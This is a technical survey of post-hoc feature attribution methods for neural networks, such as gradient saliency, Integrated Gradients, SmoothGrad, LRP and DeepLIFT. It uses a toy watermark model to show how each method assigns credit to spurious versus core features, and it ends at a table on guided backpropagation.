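# Post-hoc feature attribution since 2018: how the methods work, how they are grouped, and what they reveal about model robustness

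## What a feature attribution is, and how the methods multiplied

A feature attribution is a set of numbers that divides one prediction of a machine-learning model among the parts of its input. The parts are pixels or small patches in a photograph, words in a sentence, and table columns, such as income or age, in a loan application. When a classifier labels a photograph "fox", the attribution gives every pixel a number, positive if the pixel raised the score for "fox" and negative if it lowered it. Shown as colours over the photograph, the numbers form a heatmap, usually called a saliency map. Some of the literature uses that name only for one method, which measures how fast the score changes as each pixel changes (the gradient of the score). *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on attribution for image classifiers, lists attribution, relevance, importance,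 contribution, sensitivity and saliency as synonyms.

People want such numbers because they cannot read the reasons for a prediction off a modern neural network, which may have millions of parameters. A linear model or a small decision tree needs no separate explanation, since its coefficients or branches already show how it works. Attribution methods explain deep networks post-hoc, which means that they run after training and do not change the model. They are also local, which means that they explain one prediction at a time. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who wants to know the grounds for the diagnosis of one patient's X-ray. A single local attribution does not show what the model will do with another image, whereas a global explanation would set out the model's decision rules for all inputs.

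The quantity under division is usually the class score, or logit, which is the number a classifier gives a class before it turns the scores into probabilities. To say what a feature added to the score, one has to say what the score would have been without it, and for that most methods need a baseline, a reference input that stands for "feature absent". A black image is a common choice for photographs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, also list the average of the data, an example drawn from the training set and a blurred copy of the input. Write x for the input, x′ for the baseline, f for the class score and φ₁ to φ_d for the numbers given to the d features. Many methods then aim at a property named completeness:

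φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

If the score for "fox" is 0 on the black image and 8 on the photograph, the pixels' numbers must add up to 8.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features, which depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey show this with a model that multiplies two features, f = x₁x₂, at the input (1,1). Against the baseline (0,0), each feature gets one half, because neither has any effect without the other. Against the baseline (1,0), the first feature has not changed, so the second gets the full attribution of 1. The model and prediction are the same in both cases, and both sets of attributions sum to 1, as completeness requires.

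### The watermark model

A second toy model, in which either feature can do the work of the other, raises a harder question. Suppose that a classifier reads two features of a photograph: c, which is 1 if a certain animal is in view and 0 if it is not, and w, which is 1 if a photographer's watermark sits in the corner. Its score for the animal is

f(c,w) = min(1, c+w)

that is, the sum of the two features with a cap at 1. Ordinary training could produce such a model if most pictures of the animal came from an agency that stamps its work. The animal is a core feature, one that belongs to what the label means. The watermark is a spurious feature: it predicts the label in the training data and does not belong to what the label means.

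The same cap appears in a single-unit network that Nielsen and colleagues discuss, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1−x), where ReLU is the standard network operation that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This expression equals min(1,x), so replacing x with c+w gives the watermark model. Nielsen and colleagues use the network to explain saturation, in which the score stays at 1 and the gradient is zero once x is above 1.

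The photograph to explain shows both the animal and the watermark, so the input is (1,1) and the score is 1. The baseline is an empty picture, (0,0), with a score of 0, which leaves one point to divide between the two features. Either feature alone gives the full score, since f(1,0) = 1 and f(0,1) = 1, so a picture of an empty field with a watermark would also score 1.

Established methods disagree on what number w should get. One could argue for 0, since cropping the watermark out of this photograph doesn't change the score. But the same argument gives c a 0 too, and then the attribution accounts for none of the score. One could also argue for 1, since the watermark can produce the whole score by itself, but so can the animal, and the numbers would add up to 2. An even split satisfies completeness and treats two interchangeable features alike, but an unwary reader may conclude that removing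 the watermark would halve the score, when it would leave the score unchanged.

The question matters for model robustness, meaning how well predictions hold when inputs change. Adversarial robustness concerns small changes that an adversary picks to mislead the model, often too small for a person to notice. Robustness under data shift concerns changes in the data themselves, such as photographs from another camera, hospital or archive. The watermark model shows that a model can have the first kind of robustness at an input and still lack the second. At (1,1), an adversary can lower both features by as much as 0.5 without changing the score of 1. The model's predictions also hold in an archive without watermarks. But if the agency has stamped its empty landscapes, the model predicts the animal in every one of them.

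Testing on more photographs of the old kind may not reveal this. If the watermark and the animal always appeared together in the data, then (1,0) and (0,1) are off-manifold inputs, unlike anything in the training data or an ordinary test set. An attribution that gives w a sizeable value at (1,1) could reveal the problem from a single familiar photograph, but one that gives it 0 could not. Robustness researchers are interested in attributions largely because they hope to detect such problems this way. Attribution stability is a separate requirement that the attribution itself should barely change when a small change in the input leaves the prediction the same.

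### The methods by date

The table lists the main methods in order of appearance. It gives the year papers usually cite for each method, so a preprint may be a year or two older. Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025), in *xAI-CV*, trace the sequence for images. The date of Opti-CAM and the 2025 entry come from VisionBib, an online bibliography of computer vision. For 2026 the table lists two surveys instead of a method, one by Sarpong and Commey and the other *Unifying VXAI* by Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), which reviews ways to evaluate explanations.

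| Year | Method | In one line |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Gradient saliency | Measures how sensitive the class score is to each pixel |
| 2014 | Deconvolution and occlusion | One passes only positive signals back to the image; the other covers patches and records the drop in score |
| 2015 | Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | Hands the score back layer by layer until it reaches the input |
| 2016 | Class activation maps (CAM) | Combines a network's last feature maps, the grids that record where it detected a pattern |
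| 2016 | LIME | Fits a simple linear model to the predictions around one input |
| 2017 | Grad-CAM | Extends CAM to most image networks by weighting the maps with gradients |
| 2017 | DeepLIFT | Compares each unit's activation with its activation on the baseline |
| 2017 | Integrated Gradients | Accumulates gradients on a straight line from baseline to input |
| 2017 | SHAP | Divides the score by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff |
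| 2017 | SmoothGrad | Averages saliency maps over noisy copies of the input |
| 2018 | Grad-CAM++ | Refines Grad-CAM for images with several objects of one class |
| 2018 | RISE | Covers the image with many random masks and averages the results |
| 2019 | XRAI | Sums attributions over image regions instead of single pixels |
| 2020 | TreeSHAP | Computes exact Shapley values for ensembles of decision trees |
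| 2020 | Blur Integrated Gradients | Starts from a blurred image and sharpens it step by step |
| 2020 | Score-CAM | Weights each feature map by the score it yields when used as a mask |
| 2020 | Attention Rollout | Combines the attention weights of a transformer across its layers |
| 2021 | Chefer and colleagues' method | Adds gradient information to a transformer's attention weights |
| 2021 | Expected Gradients | Averages over many baselines from the training data |
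| 2021 | Guided Integrated Gradients | Bends the path from baseline to input to suit the model |
| 2021 | LayerCAM | Merges maps from shallow and deep layers for sharper detail |
| 2024 | Opti-CAM | Searches for the best weighting of feature maps for each image |
| 2025 | Yuan and colleagues' linear-model method | Explains predictions through an interpretable linear model |
| 2026 | Surveys | Take stock of the methods and of the ways to check them |

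The year 2018 is only a convenient marker. The volume of work grew around then, but the most widely used methods already existed. The most common ones in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* are Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME, all from 2016 and 2017. Most later methods in the table change one part of an earlier method, such as the baseline, the path, the layer or the type of network.

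### How much the literature grew

Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, searched the Scopus database for 2014 to 2025 and found that interpretability publications rose markedly from about 2018. In 2025, 8,097 publications had both "machine learning" and "interpretable" in the title, abstract or keywords. The search covers all interpretability research, not only attribution, and Palar and colleagues call their counts approximate. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also shows growth for the narrower phrase "explainable artificial intelligence", from 934 publications in 2022 to 1,274 in 2023 and 1,963 in 2024.

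Some of this increase comes from the growth of AI research overall. According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), five leading AI conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. That is a tenfold increase, or about 26% a year, though it is slightly inflated because one of the five did not meet in 2014. The count for explainable AI grew by about 45% a year between 2022 and 2024. The comparison is rough because the periods and databases differ, but explanation research seems to have grown faster than AI research overall.

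The best count of the methods themselves is older. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) searched twelve computer-science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for papers with words such as "explain" or "interpret" in the title. They found 606 papers, of which 312 introduced an explanation method. Feature importance was the most common type of explanation, and most methods explained single predictions. The true number of methods is higher, because a title search misses papers such as *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced Integrated Gradients. Sarpong and Commey, who cover only attribution and do not claim to be exhaustive, refer to dozens of methods and include 56 papers that introduce one.

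Other research evaluates the explanations themselves. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 1,459 papers and kept 362, each of which proposes a metric for evaluating explanations or a variant of one. These papers cover all kinds of explanations, including attributions. Fewer studies involve human users. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) collects 68 user studies of saliency maps from 52 publications between 2016 and 2024, most of them from after 2020.

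### Why there are so many

These reviews name several causes of the growth in methods, but none measures how much each contributed. The most obvious cause is ease of use. A post-hoc method needs no retraining, so the same software can work with many models, and open libraries such as Captum offer more than a dozen attribution methods. Nielsen and colleagues also published the code for their heatmaps online with their tutorial. For evaluation, a 2023 review cited by Dembinsky and colleagues found 86 metrics in 17 public toolkits. These tools make new variants easier to build and compare.

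New architectures created a need for new methods. Nguyen and colleagues explain that CAM worked only for networks with a particular kind of final pooling layer, a restriction that Grad-CAM removed. Methods of the CAM type also use convolutional layers, which the vision transformer, a later type of image network, does not have. It relates patches of the image to one another through attention weights, and Attention Rollout combines these weights to produce an attribution. Chefer and colleagues objected that attention alone can mislead, and used gradients as well.

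Much of the demand came from medicine, because doctors who are responsible for a diagnosis want to see what it is based on. Nguyen and colleagues report uses in glaucoma screening, chest X-rays and COVID-19 detection. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found two studies from 2019 that tested explanations with clinicians, and 23 from 2025. Even in research, though, use of explanation methods is uneven and not yet routine. In *Brain Tumor Segmentation and Grading on MRI Using Deep Learning*, 9 of the 19 studies from 2026 use Grad-CAM, whereas the broader review of brain-tumour MRI found any explanation method in only 40 of 213 studies.

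Regulation also gave researchers a legal reason to work on explanations. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation began to apply in May 2018, and Nielsen and colleagues read it as giving citizens a "right to explanation" of algorithmic decisions. That reading is contested because the binding articles restrict decisions based solely on automated processing, and only a non-binding recital explicitly mentions an explanation. It influenced researchers regardless of the legal outcome. Dembinsky and colleagues report that an EU expert group, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA also treated explainability as a crucial part of trustworthy AI.

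Few old methods disappeared as new ones arrived, probably mainly because there is no agreed test for comparing them. Researchers can compare image classifiers by counting their errors on a common benchmark, but explanations usually have no answer key, because nobody knows independently what the model relied on. If a heatmap highlights the background behind a bird, the method may be wrong, or the model may actually rely on the background. Looking at the picture does not settle which is true, yet one in three of the method papers that Nauta and colleagues examined offered only hand-picked examples as evidence. They think the "huge variation in explanation techniques" is partly due to the difficulty of quantifying interpretability. A test would have to measure faithfulness, the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model computes, whether or not it looks plausible to people.

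For all their number, the methods rest on a small stock of ideas. Sarpong and Commey sort them into five families:

- Gradient and backpropagation methods work backwards through the network, either to measure how sensitive the score is to each feature or to hand the score back layer by layer.
- Path methods accumulate those sensitivities on the way from the baseline to the input.
- CAM-style methods weight the feature maps of a late layer and enlarge the result to the size of the image.
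- Perturbation methods hide or alter parts of the input and record how the score responds.
- Shapley methods average what each feature adds to many different combinations of the others.

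## Methods that use gradients and path integrals

Gradients take little extra computation to obtain for feature attribution, because deep-learning software already computes them for training. During training, a backward pass through the network computes how the output depends on each weight. The same pass can continue to the input to compute the rate at which the class score changes with each pixel. Gradient saliency uses these rates as they are, and gradient times input multiplies each by the value of its pixel. SmoothGrad averages the rates over noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients (IG) accumulates them along a path from the baseline to the input.

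The table lists each method's formula, the compute it needs, and its result on the watermark model, f(c,w) = min(1, c+w). The input is the photograph (1,1), which contains both the animal and the watermark.

| Method | Number for feature i | Gradients to compute | Result for (c,w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | ∂f/∂xᵢ at x | 1 | (0, 0) |
| Gradient times input | xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ at x | 1 | (0, 0) |
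| SmoothGrad | Average of ∂f/∂xᵢ over noisy copies of x | About 50 | About (0.08, 0.08), with noise of standard deviation 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · average of ∂f/∂xᵢ between x′ and x | 20 to 300 | (1/2, 1/2), from the baseline (0,0) |

### Gradient saliency and gradient times input

To make a gradient saliency map, one runs the image forward through the network, then runs a single backward pass from the score of one class. A colour pixel has three values, so it gets three gradients. The original 2013 method keeps the largest in absolute value, according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

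A pixel's gradient is the rate at which the score changes with the pixel's value. If the gradient is 2, raising the value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. The calculation uses no baseline and the gradients do not add up to the score, so a pixel's gradient is not its share of the prediction. The gradient's sign can also depend on whether an object is lighter or darker than its background. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a ball classifier, whose gradients would be negative on a dark ball against a bright background and positive on a white ball against a dark background. The paper reports that taking absolute values gave clearer maps on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but absolute values do not show whether a pixel counted for or against the class.

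The map is blank on the watermark model because the score is saturated. At (1,1) the sum c+w is 2, well above the cap of 1, so a small change in either feature leaves the score at 1 and both gradients are 0. These zeros correctly describe the effect of small changes, but they are misleading about where the score came from, since removing both features would reduce it to 0.

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) require attribution methods to satisfy a basic condition they call sensitivity. If an input and its baseline differ in one feature and get different predictions, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. They show that gradients violate this condition in the saturating network 1 − ReLU(1−x), and they find that in large networks the violation makes gradients focus on irrelevant features.

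Gradient times input is based on linear models. If a score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient with respect to x₁ is w₁, and multiplying it by x₁ gives exactly what the first feature contributes. The watermark model is linear below its cap, so the method works there. At (0.3, 0.3) the gradients are (1, 1) and the products are (0.3, 0.3), which add up to the score of 0.6. At (1, 1), where the score is capped, the gradients are 0 and so are the products.

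Multiplying the gradient by the input also gives black pixels in a photograph an attribution of 0 when black is encoded as 0, as it usually is. Smilkov and colleagues note that the map would therefore never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier recognised the ball correctly. The product also looks sharper than the plain gradient, partly because it includes edges from the photograph that are absent from the gradient.

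### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of real photographs are seldom blank, but they are noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the picture. Smilkov and colleagues considered that the scatter might be a faithful description of the network, but they suspected something more superficial. They changed a photograph by an amount too small for a person to notice and followed the gradient of one pixel along the way. The model classified every intermediate image correctly, while the gradient fluctuated sharply. They concluded that the gradient at a single point is less meaningful than an average over its neighbourhood, which SmoothGrad estimates by sampling:

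SmoothGradᵢ(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x + εₖ)

Each εₖ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues found that a σ of 10% to 20% of the image's range of values worked well on most images, and that using more than 50 samples made little visible difference.

SmoothGrad's average can be calculated exactly for the watermark model. Each gradient is 1 where c+w is below 1 and 0 where it is above, so SmoothGrad gives both features a score equal to the probability that noise brings the sum below 1. With σ = 0.5 on each feature, the noisy sum has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5·√2 ≈ 0.71. The cap of 1 is then 1.41 standard deviations below the mean, and the sum falls below it with probability about 0.08.

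That result needs far more noise than the method normally uses. With σ = 0.2, the top of the recommended range, the probability drops to about 0.0002, and about 99% of 50-sample runs would return exactly 0. SmoothGrad can clean up a noisy map, but it helps with saturation only if the noise is large enough to move some samples to where the function still slopes.

The original paper's evidence for SmoothGrad is visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those of plain gradients and IG. They counted a map as coherent if, for example, it highlighted the object rather than the background. This standard is awkward for robustness work because a faithful map of the watermark model should highlight the watermark.

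### Integrated Gradients

IG deals with saturation by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline x′ to the input x, including the stretch where the score is still rising. Its formula is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. If the input is a photograph and the baseline is black, the points in between are copies of the photograph that grow steadily brighter. Integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradient of the model's output with respect to each pixel over these copies, then multiplies the average by the pixel's change from baseline to input.

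In the watermark model, the line from (0,0) to (1,1) passes through the points (α,α), where the score is min(1, 2α). The score rises until α reaches 1/2 and then stays flat, so the gradient for each feature is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, and averages 1/2. Each feature changes by 1, so the attribution is (1/2, 1/2). IG therefore accounts for the full score at a saturated input, contrary to Nielsen and colleagues, who list it among the methods that fail on saturation.

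The completeness of IG follows from the chain rule. Let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the score along the line. Then

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

f(x) − f(x′) = g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα = Σᵢ IGᵢ(x)

Sundararajan and colleagues state the result for functions that are continuous and have gradients almost everywhere. This includes ReLU networks, which are continuous and lack gradients only at their kinks.

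In practice, a sum over m evenly spaced points approximates the integral. With one point and a black baseline, the sum is gradient times input. With 20 points, each feature of the watermark model gets 0.45 (taking the gradient at the kink as zero), and the total is 0.90 when it should be 1. With 50 points, the total is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 points to come within 5%, though a translation model took 100 to 1,000. They advise users to compare the total with f(x) − f(x′) and add points if the two differ.

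Completeness also gives attributions a meaning that gradients lack. Both *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) treat it as the reason each attribution can be read as a signed contribution to the change in output. For a model that predicts whether a molecule is active against a protein, Sundararajan and colleagues could report that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%.

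They also used IG to find faults in models. In a related chemistry network, IG gave identical attributions to atoms with different neighbours, which led them to a flaw in the architecture. In a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, the name "charles" was a trigger for yes/no questions, a spurious feature like the watermark.

Saturation can still cause problems for IG because large networks often reach a high score early on the line and stay near it for the rest. Attributions over that plateau must sum to almost zero, but individual pixels can still collect sizeable positive and negative amounts that cancel out. Wang and colleagues describe Split IG, a variant that stops integrating once the score has made most of its rise. This leaves out the plateau but loses some completeness. In the watermark model, stopping at 90% of the rise gives each feature 0.45.

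### Choosing the baseline

Completeness holds for every baseline, so it can't be used to choose one. The choice changes the attributions for the earlier model f = x₁x₂ at (1,1). With the baseline (0,0), both gradients equal α along the line and average 1/2, so IG is (1/2, 1/2). With the baseline (1,0), x₁ − x′₁ is 0 and the second feature's gradient stays at 1 along the line, so IG is (0, 1).

Changing the baseline can also reduce the watermark's attribution to zero. If the baseline is an unstamped photograph of the animal, (1, 0), the score is 1 at both ends of the line and IG is (0, 0). With an empty picture as the baseline, the watermark gets half the credit for the score. Both results are correct for their own baselines, but a heatmap alone does not show which baseline the user chose.

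Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no signal of its own. A low score is not enough because someone could perturb a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero, and attributions computed from that baseline would contain artefacts of the picture. They use a black image for image models. For text models, they set the numerical vectors that represent the words to zero, which works well in their experience although no real sentence corresponds to it.

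With a black baseline, IG assigns zero attribution to every black pixel, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. Wang and colleagues point out that IG therefore fails to highlight the body of a black object. It would also fail to highlight a watermark in black lettering, however heavily the model relied on it. In tabular data, 0 often has its own meaning, such as no income, and may be a poor way to represent "absent".

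Expected Gradients replaces the single baseline with many, drawn from a distribution such as the training data, and averages the resulting attributions. Each sample pairs one random baseline with one random point on the line between that baseline and the input, so a hundred samples need only a hundred gradients. A black pixel, which would receive no attribution with a black baseline, can receive one here because it differs from the same pixel in most training images.

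The attribution then depends on what the training data contain. Suppose that half the training photographs are (1,1) and half are (0,0). The (1,1) baselines give attributions of (0, 0) and the (0,0) baselines give (1/2, 1/2), so the average is (1/4, 1/4). If stamped animals make up 90% of the data, the average falls to (0.05, 0.05). In this example, the spurious feature's attribution shrinks as the feature becomes more common in the training data, although the model has not changed.

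Boundary-based IG, another variant, uses the closest input that the model classifies differently as its baseline. Each attribution therefore measures how much a feature helps separate the image from the other class, rather than how much it adds to the score starting from a blank input. If the watermark model predicts the animal whenever the score exceeds 1/2, the closest point on the boundary is (1/4, 1/4), and each feature again gets 1/4.

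### Changing the path

The chain-rule argument works for any smooth path from baseline to input, so every path gives a complete attribution, but the choice of path can entirely change how the score is split between features. If the path for the watermark model adds the animal first and then the watermark, the whole rise in score happens while the animal is being added and the attribution is (1, 0), whereas the opposite order gives (0, 1). Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it treats interchangeable features alike, and they prove that it is the only path that always does.

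Later methods give up this guarantee to try to produce cleaner maps. Guided IG builds its path in steps, each time moving the pixels with the smallest gradients, perhaps a tenth of them, to their final values before the rest. The path therefore avoids regions where the score changes steeply, which Wang and colleagues identify as one source of noise.

If the watermark model's score is changed to min(1, c + 1.1w), making it slightly more sensitive to the watermark, ordinary IG attributes about 0.48 to the animal and 0.52 to the watermark. Guided IG moves the animal first because its gradient is smaller, and the score reaches its cap before the watermark changes. It therefore attributes 1 to the animal and 0 to the watermark, even though the watermark has the larger effect. A rule for avoiding noise can thus also hide a feature that matters, though this two-feature example cannot show how often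 that happens in photographs.

Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. Full blurring leaves only the average colour, so the user does not have to choose a separate baseline. Outlines change most as the image sharpens, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Blur IG's maps tend to follow the edges of objects.

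Kim and colleagues' method, Spectral IG (May 2026), also moves from coarse to fine but leaves the baseline black. For each colour channel, it applies singular value decomposition to the grid of differences between image and baseline. This standard matrix technique splits the grid into a sum of simple patterns ranked by size. In natural images, the largest patterns usually hold the broad layout, while the smallest hold texture and noise. The path adds the large patterns first. A setting called overlap controls how gradually the others follow, and at its maximum of 1 the method becomes ordinary IG. Kim and colleagues use 0.4.

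Their main metric, DiffID, combines two tests. One adds pixels to an image in order of attribution and tracks the model's confidence; the other removes them in the same order. DiffID subtracts the removal result from the addition result, so higher is better. On ImageNet, with three standard networks, they obtained these values:

| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
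| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

Spectral IG had the best DiffID in seven of nine settings, which included two smaller datasets of pets and flowers. It took 1.21 seconds per image, compared with 1.05 for IG. In another test, Kim and colleagues removed the highest-ranked half of the pixels from the small CIFAR-10 images and retrained the network. Accuracy fell to about 30%, lower than for any rival method.

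Much of the advantage over IG seems to come from IG's poor results with a black baseline. On 500 ImageNet images with ResNet18, Kim and colleagues also tried a blurred baseline, which raised IG's score from 0.156 to 0.304 and lowered Spectral IG's from 0.345 to 0.314. With an average-colour baseline, Guided IG scored 0.332 and Spectral IG 0.325. IG users could therefore get most of the improvement by changing the baseline and keeping the straight path. Spectral IG's results still vary least between baselines, which is useful when no baseline is the obvious choice.

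The results also depend on which model output is explained. Kim and colleagues attributed the predicted probability. When they attributed the class score instead, Spectral IG's DiffID fell in all nine settings, by 0.129 on average. In a pilot study on text, the method came close to ordinary IG only when the overlap was large. They note that ordering the patterns by size does not guarantee faithfulness, which still has to be tested experimentally.

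### Regions instead of pixels

XRAI divides the image into regions of similar colour and texture, adds up the IG values of the pixels in each region, and ranks the regions. Because IG with a black baseline gives black pixels zero attribution, XRAI combines it with IG from a white baseline. A few regions are easier to understand than thousands of separate pixels, and scattered noise tends to cancel out in the sum.

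The division into regions limits what the map can show. A watermark in a corner can form its own region with its own score, but one stamped across the animal may fall in the same region as the animal. That region would then get the full score of 1 for the watermark model, and the map would look just like that of a model that recognises only the animal.

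## Methods that pass relevance back through the layers or weight feature maps

Gradients are rates of change, so gradient-based methods have to multiply or accumulate them to get shares of the score. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead starts with the score, treats it as "relevance" at the output unit, divides it among the units of the layer below, and repeats this until the relevance reaches the pixels. DeepLIFT does the same with the difference between the score and the baseline's score. Grad-CAM and its relatives go back only to a late layer and build a coarse map from that layer's activations.

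### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the relevance in every layer to add up to the class score. This conservation property resembles completeness, but it needs no baseline because it divides f(x) rather than f(x) − f(x′). Many divisions satisfy it, including some with no sensible meaning, so the method also needs a rule for the shares. The basic rule, LRP-0, gives each input of a unit a share in proportion to what it contributed to that unit:

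Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢwᵢⱼ / (bⱼ + Σₕ aₕwₕⱼ)] · Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i in the lower layer, wᵢⱼ is its weight into unit j in the layer above, and Rⱼ is the relevance already assigned to unit j. The bias bⱼ is a constant that unit j adds to its inputs.

For example, suppose a unit with no bias has three inputs, with activations 2, 1 and 1 and weights 1, 1 and −1. Their contributions are 2, 1 and −1, which sum to 2. If the unit has a relevance of 4, LRP-0 passes down 4, 2 and −2. The third input's share is negative because it lowered the sum. If an input feeds several units, its relevance is the sum of its shares from all of them.

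The common variants change the weighting of the contributions. For the same unit they give:

| Rule | Change to LRP-0 | Shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | None | 4, 2, −2 | 4 |
| LRP-ε, with ε = 2 | Adds ε to the size of the denominator | 2, 1, −1 | 2 |
| LRP-γ, with γ = 1 | Multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ | 3.2, 1.6, −0.8 | 4 |
| LRP-αβ, with α = 1 and β = 0 | Counts only positive contributions | 2.67, 1.33, 0 | 4 |

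The ε rule absorbs half of the relevance here because ε is as large as the sum of the contributions. A unit whose contributions summed to 20 would lose only about 9%. The rule therefore mostly removes relevance from units whose contributions are small or cancel out.

Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, recommend different LRP rules for different depths. LRP-0 follows the gradient closely and picks up its noise in deep networks, so they use it only in the very top layers. They use LRP-ε in the fully connected layers near the output. In the convolutional layers, where the effect of a single pixel is hard to isolate, they use LRP-γ or LRP-αβ, which favor positive contributions and so spread relevance over groups of pixels. The procedure takes about as much computation as one backward pass, so researchers can compute maps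 for a whole dataset and cluster them to look for spurious features.

To apply LRP to the watermark model, one first has to write it as a network:

h = ReLU(1 − c − w), f = 1 − h

At the input (1,1), h is 0 and the score is 1. The output unit has a bias of 1 and a single input, h, which contributes nothing, so the bias receives all the relevance and c and w get 0. Bach and colleagues mention the option of redistributing a bias's relevance over the unit's inputs. An even redistribution at both units would give c and w 1/2 each. But it would also give positive or negative relevance to features the model doesn't use. With a third input of weight zero, c and w would get 2/3 each and the irrelevant feature would get −1/3.

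Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that the blank result follows from how LRP-ε is defined. They show that LRP-ε is gradient times input with the slope of each activation function replaced by the ratio of its output to its input. For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. On ReLU networks, LRP-ε therefore gives the same result as gradient times input, apart from what the stabiliser ε absorbs, and fails on saturation in the same way.

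### DeepLIFT

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT, a method designed to address saturation. The paper's first example is a small network identical to the watermark model. DeepLIFT runs both the baseline and the input through the network and records how much each unit's value changes. Its Rescale rule then replaces the slope of each activation function with a multiplier, the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input.

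| Quantity | Baseline (0,0) | Input (1,1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − c − w | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| f | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ReLU's multiplier is (−1)/(−2) = 1/2, although its slope at the input is 0. The weight from the animal to the hidden unit is −1, and so is the weight from h to the score, so the multiplier from c to f is (−1) · 1/2 · (−1) = 1/2. Since c changes by 1, its attribution is 1/2. The same calculation for w also gives 1/2, so the attributions are (1/2, 1/2), the same as with IG, but computing them takes one backward pass instead of dozens.

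*White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) describes choosing a baseline image with a specific property, so that the attribution measures how the input differs from it. If the baseline is an unstamped photograph of the animal, DeepLIFT gives (0, 0), as IG did.

Ancona and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as a one-step approximation of IG that is usually good on simple models. They also prove that DeepLIFT matches LRP-ε if the baseline is zero, the network has no biases and its activation functions return 0 for an input of 0. Nielsen and colleagues state more loosely that the Rescale rule is equivalent to gradient times input. On the watermark model, which has biases, the Rescale rule gives (1/2, 1/2) and gradient times input gives (0, 0).

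Biases also affect how stable attributions are. In an example from Shrikumar and colleagues, a single unit computes ReLU(x − 10). When x rises from 9.99 to 10.01, the output rises from 0 to 0.01, but gradient times input jumps from 0 to 10.01, leaving −10 for the bias. At x = 10.01, DeepLIFT with a baseline of 0 attributes only 0.01 to x.

The Rescale rule works poorly for scores that need two features at once. If the score is min(c, w) and the input is (1, 0.8), both Rescale and IG assign the whole 0.8 to the smaller feature. A second rule, RevealCancel, treats the positive and negative contributions to a unit separately and averages the effect of each with and without the other. In this example, it assigns 0.4 to each feature.

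Shrikumar and colleagues tested this on simulated DNA into which they had inserted known short patterns. One output of their network had to detect sequences that contained two patterns together. Gradient times input, IG and the Rescale rule occasionally missed one of the two, and using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. Using RevealCancel in every layer added noise, because the rule can also give credit to the inputs of units that never fired.

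### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation are ordinary backward passes with a different treatment of ReLUs. The gradient passes through a ReLU only if the unit was active in the forward pass. Deconvolution ignores the forward pass and lets through only positive signals, while guided backpropagation imposes both conditions. For a signal of size 2, the results are:

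| Unit in the forward pass | Signal from above | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Active | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Inactive | +2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Inactive | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

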